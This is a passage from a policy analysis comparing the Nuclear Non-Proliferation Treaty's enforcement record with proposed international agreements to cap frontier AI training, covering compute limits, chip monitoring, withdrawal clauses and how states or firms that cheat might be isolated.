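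Cutting the number of real players from 190 to nine makes restraint about six times as valuable, but that is not enough to explain the treaty's survival. Even with nine players, the chance of getting through 56 years without a false alarm is under 1%, and there were real breaches too. An agreement of this kind would have ended long ago, however few states mattered.

The last row assumes that states react only to alarms in their own region, which would make the treaty in practice a collection of regional bargains. Iraq's noncompliance, for example, gave Japan little reason to build a bomb. But even a group of four states has only about a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a false alarm for 56 years, and Kaplow's result for other regions suggests that distant cheating has some effect.

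A small number of players helps more by making targeted enforcement feasible. Nine parties had programmes in over half a century, or about one new case every six years, so the enforcers could usually concentrate on one or two at a time. If 40 parties had started programmes at once, even the United States and the Soviet Union together would have struggled to penalise them all.

### The explanations against the four cases

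The table gives the main fact in each case that bears on each explanation.

| Explanation | Iraq | North Korea | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Poor fit: the others tightened the rules after the discovery | Partial: more talk of a South Korean bomb, no known programme | Good: the programme ended and nobody followed | Partial: a Saudi threat to match a bomb, no known programme |
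| Core of enforcers | Good: war, disarmament and an embargo | Poor on the cheater, better on its neighbours | Good: sanctions, a seized ship and a deal | Good until 2018; the core has since split |
| Security guarantees | Some: American forces protected the Gulf states | Strong: Japan and South Korea | Little relevance | Some: new Saudi pacts with Pakistan and the United States |
| Norms and reputation | Some: states accepted tougher inspections | Fits Japan better than South Korea | Some: Libya wanted normal relations | Weak: Iran denies wanting a bomb but keeps inspectors out |
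| Treaty's own effect | Weak: inspectors missed the programme | Good at detection, poor at correction | Weak: inspectors missed it | Mixed: a tip led to inspections, which Iran now restricts |
| Few real players | Good: the neighbours could not easily respond | Fails: two neighbours could | Good | Good so far: Saudi Arabia and Turkey have no enrichment plant |

North Korea is the most informative case because it is the only one in which a cheater got the bomb while neighbouring treaty members could have built their own fairly soon. Protection and the fear of American penalties hold up best as explanations there. Elsewhere, the shortage of neighbours capable of building a bomb could by itself explain most of the continued compliance.

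Several pairs of explanations cannot be told apart on this record. A state that depends on the United States for its defence also has the most to lose from American penalties, so protection and penalties explain South Korea's restraint equally well. A list of treaty members cannot distinguish states that the treaty restrained from those that would have abstained anyway, because both behave in exactly the same way. The American sanctions laws arrived within a few years of the treaty and the suppliers' rules, so statistics on timing cannot separate their effects. Norms are also hard to separate from enforcement, since Miller expects states that depend on the United States to be more sensitive to the norms it sponsors.

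### If the enforcers stop

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if the core of enforcers breaks up, and it can break up in two ways.

One is for Russia and China to stop cooperating. With d = 2c and δ = 0.95, deterring a cheater takes a penalty of about 1.05c a year. Suppose a united core could impose 1.5c on a country like Iran, of which 0.7c depends on Russian and Chinese trade. Without Russia and China, the penalty falls to 0.8c, which is too small to deter cheating. For South Korea or Japan, almost all of the penalty would come from the United States, so losing Russian and Chinese cooperation would hardly matter. This is roughly the situation in December 2026. Iran and North Korea have escaped further UN pressure, and no American ally is known to have started a programme.

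The other is for the United States to withdraw its protection or stop punishing friends. The states to watch would then be the dependent and capable ones that Miller thinks the threat of sanctions has held back. His argument implies that if such states began programmes, some would misjudge Washington and give in once it imposed sanctions, as South Korea and Taiwan did in the 1970s. A larger share of American sanctions would then succeed because deterrence had weakened. If the parties' lack of interest in the bomb is the real explanation, little should change in either case, apart from a few states with dangerous neighbours.

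Several analysts think the decline has begun. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American tools against proliferation, from alliances to sanctions and sabotage, are becoming less effective, and Gheorghe warned in 2019 that the conditions for restraining suppliers might be eroding. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that the superpowers still have good reason to cooperate but only a short time to do it. To keep sanctions usable, Miller (2019) wanted governments to grant relief quickly once a state complied, with export credits if necessary, and to put nuclear disputes ahead of their other quarrels with that state. The United States had done the opposite in 2018, when it left the Iran deal and reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying.

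## Would an AI agreement be able to isolate a cheater in the same way?

Several researchers have proposed an international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems, often modeled on the NPT. Under the NPT, a few strong states could punish a cheater while everyone else went on complying. This worked because one breach usually did little harm to most parties, and because the enforcers could withstand the effects of the penalties on themselves. An AI agreement would meet some of these conditions better than the NPT does and others much worse.

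### What an agreement would limit

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The total for a training run roughly indicates how capable the model will be, so most proposals would cap it.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Its researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental work, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have governments do the following:

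- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and monitor those above 10^22;
- keep any group of more than 16 H100s (a chip made by Nvidia), or their equivalent, in a monitored facility;
- ban research that makes training more efficient.

The compute ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limits into the hardware, for example with tamper-proof caps or chips that need a licence to keep running.

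No AI agreement of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

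When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not limit how anyone trains it.

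### For and against the nuclear model

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reported that the strongest verification system of each kind, including IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure, though few states have tried to cheat under these systems. States also accepted intrusions that once looked unthinkable, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker concluded with "qualified optimism" that, given enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than the verification problems governments had already managed.

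*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements and also put verification first. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours an IAEA-style body for AI that would respond to a first breach with compulsory repairs and closer monitoring.

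The critics focus on what happens after detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the IAEA works only with states' consent, cannot enforce anything itself and took decades to build, while AI is moving much faster. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) mainly objects that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies, and that North Korea faced limited consequences for leaving the NPT. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the enforcers keep the weapon they deny to others, and that Iran's case shows how long consequences can take to follow detection.

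Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and rejected non-proliferation as a goal for AI. They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that restricting AI to a few hands would create single points of failure. They would rather make societies better able to withstand misuse.

Baker and the enforcement critics could both be right, since inspectors quickly caught North Korea but it still acquired nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more fundamentally, because they doubt there is anything a treaty could usefully contain.

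### How much harm one cheater does

North Korea's bomb barely affected the safety of Peru or Portugal. But Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everyone as much as a mass exchange of hydrogen bombs. If they are right, the NPT's record is nowhere near good enough for an AI agreement. Of the nine parties that have run weapons programmes, eight have so far stopped short of a bomb. An enforcement system with an eight-in-nine chance of stopping each cheater has only about a 35% chance of stopping nine in a row. Even with a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the nine got through.

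If advanced AI gives a cheater something less drastic, such as faster growth and better cyberweapons, its rivals suffer most and the NPT is a closer comparison. Either way, the agreement's survival depends on how the other capable parties respond once they learn of a breach.

In an invented example, two rivals each get a payoff of 1 while both hold back from building superintelligence. One then cheats, and the other must choose whether to keep holding back or race. Each project has a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. Without a disaster, the other rival gets 0.4 if it holds back, and each gets 0.8 if both race.

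| What the other party does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Goes on complying | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Races | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65 |
| Stops the cheater, at a cost of s | 1 − s |

A government with these beliefs has good reason to sign the agreement, since 1 is better than 0.65. But once its rival cheats, it will race unless it can stop the rival at a loss of less than 0.35. It would keep complying alone only if it put the risk of disaster at more than 50% per project. Governments may therefore fear disaster enough to sign a treaty but not nearly enough to keep to it after a serious breach, unless they can stop the cheater at little loss to themselves.

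The NPT rarely depended on what it would take to stop a cheater, because most parties could keep complying at little loss to themselves. In an AI agreement, what it would take to stop a cheater would matter far more, and it would vary greatly depending on who the cheater was.

### Enforcers who would have to restrain themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union punished other states for seeking a weapon that both of them kept. This was unfair, but it made enforcement easier for them because the NPT took away none of their warheads. An AI agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would hold the United States and China to the same limit as everyone else.

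Equal limits would remove one of the NPT's oldest grievances, but they would also require much more of the enforcers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts at about seven months over China. In September Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

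The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide than the NPT to an AI deal between two rivals that limit themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had no time limit, but the United States left it in 2019, blaming Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. Under New START, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas that June. Wasil and colleagues note that both sides still promised to respect the numerical limits. Nobody isolated the party that Washington accused in either case, since there was no stronger power to do it.

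The enforcers would also need to trust each other not to use penalties for their own advantage. The most obvious penalty for a cheater is to cut off its supply of AI chips, but the United States already does this to China to hold back a competitor. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American curbs on chips as a test of the truce. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that any penalty run by the United States served American companies.

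### How many could cheat

Few states can train the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest competitor would need perhaps two years if both countries paused. By comparison, about 40 countries had the know-how to build a nuclear weapon in 2004. An AI agreement could start with the two or three parties that matter, which would make bargaining and monitoring easier.

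The NPT never had to deal with a company building a bomb. The nearest thing was Khan's network, which sold parts and drawings to governments. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and they have small staffs compared with a weapons programme. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical. Iraq's programme had several times as many people and still went unnoticed for a decade.

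A small, well-known profession is easier to watch than a large one. The draft would have each government track where former AI researchers work, and would let American and Chinese officials interview them. But millions of people have basic training in the field, and nobody could watch them all if new methods made it possible to build dangerous systems with ordinary computers.

### How fast the enforcers would have to move

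The Security Council first sanctioned Iran 52 months after the exposure of Natanz in August 2002. Iran ran few centrifuges in that time, so the delay did limited damage.

AI leaves much less room for delay. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours. The table shows what that pace would mean over delays from the Iran case and from proposals for an AI agreement.

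| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines in the superintelligence draft, if all goes smoothly | About 6 days | 4% |
| NPT withdrawal notice | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Iran, from finding to referral, 2025–26 | 15 months | About 18 times |
| Iran, from exposure to first UN sanctions | 52 months | More than 20,000 times |

At the last figure, 27 hours would grow to about 300 years of work, and nobody should expect the trend to hold that long. A cheater working alone under a chip embargo would also advance more slowly than a whole industry does today. But even a small fraction of that growth would let a cheater win the race before the first sanctions.

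Scher and colleagues would therefore set deadlines in hours and days. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a suspected site after an inspection order. The order has no deadline, and it needs the consent of the agreement's Executive Council. The council's founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year for each country. The IAEA carried out more than 200 in Iraq in under four months before the 2003 war.

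The warning time before a breach would also be short. The 2015 deal tried to keep Iran a year away from having enough material for one bomb. A country with many AI data centres already has the equipment it needs, and it could switch within days from running old models to training a new one. Scher and colleagues considered having states scrap their chips, which might mean that a state that decided to cheat would need a decade to succeed, but they judged this too costly and chose inspection.

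### Chips, data centres and copied files

Iraq finished its enrichment magnets domestically, but no country could improvise advanced AI chips that way. Only a few companies can make them, and a large training run needs thousands. The 16 H100s that the draft allows without monitoring can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations.

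Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Baker thinks inspectors could check chips with methods much like those they already use for nuclear material, but wants researchers to develop ways to do this without exposing companies' data and software. An AI agreement would therefore start with better physical choke points than the NPT had.

Limits on computing would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite figures showing that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and any government or rich company could then reach it within the legal ceiling. This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, since a few people with ordinary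 computers might make an important discovery.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a greater problem. Inspectors have a chance of noticing if someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no accounting system can detect the theft by checking the stock. No return clause can undo it either. A thief with the weights of an advanced model would skip the expensive training run. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could reach it in little more than a day.

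### What members would get, and what they would give up

Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to safe uses of AI, much as the NPT does with civilian nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses an earlier proposal by Klein and Patrick to make access to AI conditional on compliance. The draft from Scher and colleagues would let only members own large numbers of AI chips, and would permit existing models and specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. For most countries, which have no prospect of leading in AI, this might be better than what they have now.

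Restraint would cost the leading countries more than it does under the NPT. Going without a bomb does not slow a state's economic growth, but Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially for a long time. If it added two percentage points a year, members that held back would be about 9% poorer after five years than they could have been, and companies would keep reminding them of this.

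Training AI carries little stigma that could make up for this. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. But a training run does not itself kill anyone, and AI has not caused a disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

### How the drafts treat breach and exit

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish enforcement that prevents a breach from enforcement that follows one. Licences, purchaser checks and caps built into the chips would stop most illegal training runs, and regulators would seize chips or fine data centres when a run got past these controls. They compare this to taxation, where employers withhold most of the tax due and auditors pursue the rest. This approach is much better suited to controlling firms under a functioning government than to controlling governments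 themselves.

Scher and colleagues propose penalties for states that begin with sanctions and visa bans and end with "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, the seizure of chips and air strikes. Any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take these actions without a prior vote, much as one party could trigger snapback in the Iran deal, and the others would promise not to treat them as aggression. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

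That avoids the veto but makes mistaken punishments more likely. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on their own evidence, which was wrong. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes also ended inspections at the key plants and left the IAEA unable to say where the uranium was. Bombing a data centre could likewise leave inspectors unable to locate its chips.

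The proposals differ most on leaving.

| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Indefinite since 1995 | Unlimited | Five years, then agreed conditions for relaxing the limits, a two-year extension or termination |
| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Condition for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | The same, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters | Extraordinary events |
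| Main pressure on states | Penalties from a core of enforcers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force, even after withdrawal | Reputation |

(Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three.)

Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If a state outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, the members would need to be free to respond by the time its data centre was ready. Without such an outsider, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a state which leaves will build superintelligence. They would use their twelve months to remove its chips, and afterwards treat it like any other suspect. This would close the loophole that North Korea used, which the NPT's parties have failed to close for more than twenty years.

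The United States and China seem unlikely to hand over their data centres as a condition of leaving. A government that feared falling behind would more likely stay in and cheat, or leave and keep its chips. Finke makes the related point that the less freedom an agreement leaves its members, the more likely one is to violate it. The draft's exit terms would probably be enforceable only against states unable to resist them.

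### If a small state cheats

Suppose a country of ten million people secretly buys chips through front companies, as Libya bought centrifuge parts. With 1,000 H100s at full speed, it could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days. That would be a clear violation but not very dangerous by itself, since companies trained larger models in 2025. To reach 10^27 FLOP within about four months, the country would need 100,000 chips, which would cost over $3 billion and draw more than 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding a cluster that large, and the chip makers' home countries could cut off spare parts and replacements.

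A targeted response would probably work here, and faster than it did against Iraq or Libya. In the invented example above, the cost of stopping the cheater, s, would be well under 0.35, and no other state would gain much by racing.

Three things could keep an AI agreement from isolating a cheater. The cheater might have a protector, as Iran now has in Russia and China. It might start with stolen model weights, which could let it do a lot of harm with a small, well-hidden cluster. Or the agreement might be several years old, and enough research might have evaded the ban that a few thousand chips could be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Then the enforcers would face many small cheaters at once, which the NPT's enforcers never did.

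### If a firm cheats

A cheater would be easiest to isolate if it were a company and its home government wanted to act. A company cannot defend its data centres against its own government. Officials can cut the power, seize the chips and arrest the directors without a Security Council vote or any risk of war. They can also penalise one firm while letting its competitors keep their licences.

The other parties would have to judge whether a government had really disowned a violation by one of its companies. Outsiders faced the same question when South Korea disowned its scientists' experiments and when Pakistan pardoned Khan. If an American or Chinese company broke the limit and got a much better model, its government would have to give up the model as well as punish the company, and the rival government would watch closely for signs that copies of the weights still existed.

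Leniency toward governments that promptly report violations by their own firms would help, for the same reason the Board treated confessions gently. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could carry these reports if the two sides decide what each must do after an alert. Protecting informants would also help. Scher and colleagues would offer them asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. They point out that the NPT has no similar protections, although informants have been important to its enforcement, as in Taiwan.

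*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests the Financial Action Task Force, rather than the NPT, as a model for controls on companies. The task force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and gets countries to align their laws with them without a formal treaty. The same approach could make cloud companies in many countries check who is renting their chips. A government that did not comply could lose access to the market, a penalty targeted at that government.

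### If the United States or China cheats

Nobody could isolate the cheater in this case. The other power is the only enforcer of similar strength, and it could race, use force or accept the breach. Air strikes on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, even if the agreement provided that they were not aggression. In the invented example, s would be far above 0.35, and the other power would race.

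That leaves the threat of collapse, which in the simple unravelling model is far stronger between two parties than among 190. But the model assumes that a cheater's advantage lasts one year before the others catch up. If the first state to build superintelligence kept its advantage for good, it would have nothing to fear from a rival that stopped complying later.

Catching a breach early therefore matters a great deal. A rival that learned of it within a few months could restart its own programme while the gap was still small, so cheating would only bring back the race that both had agreed to stop. With good mutual inspection, the prospect of a renewed race might hold Washington and Beijing to a limit, much as it held the two nuclear superpowers to theirs for a time. But it would give them no way to preserve the limit after a serious breach.

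Scher and colleagues mention hardware that might change this. Each side could install a switch in the other's data centres that would shut them down permanently, or every new chip could need regular approval from several governments. A cheater would then lose its declared computing power immediately, without a war. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, in which case the great powers have little more than their reputations to lose. The switches would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because each side would know that the other could disable much of its economy and would have a reason to act first.

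Other members could not take over enforcement. Europe, Japan and South Korea together provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, so they could hurt a cheater somewhat, but several of them depend on the United States for their defence. They might well go on complying after the two leading powers had stopped. The agreement would then still include nearly every country, as the NPT does, but it would no longer limit the states it was written for.
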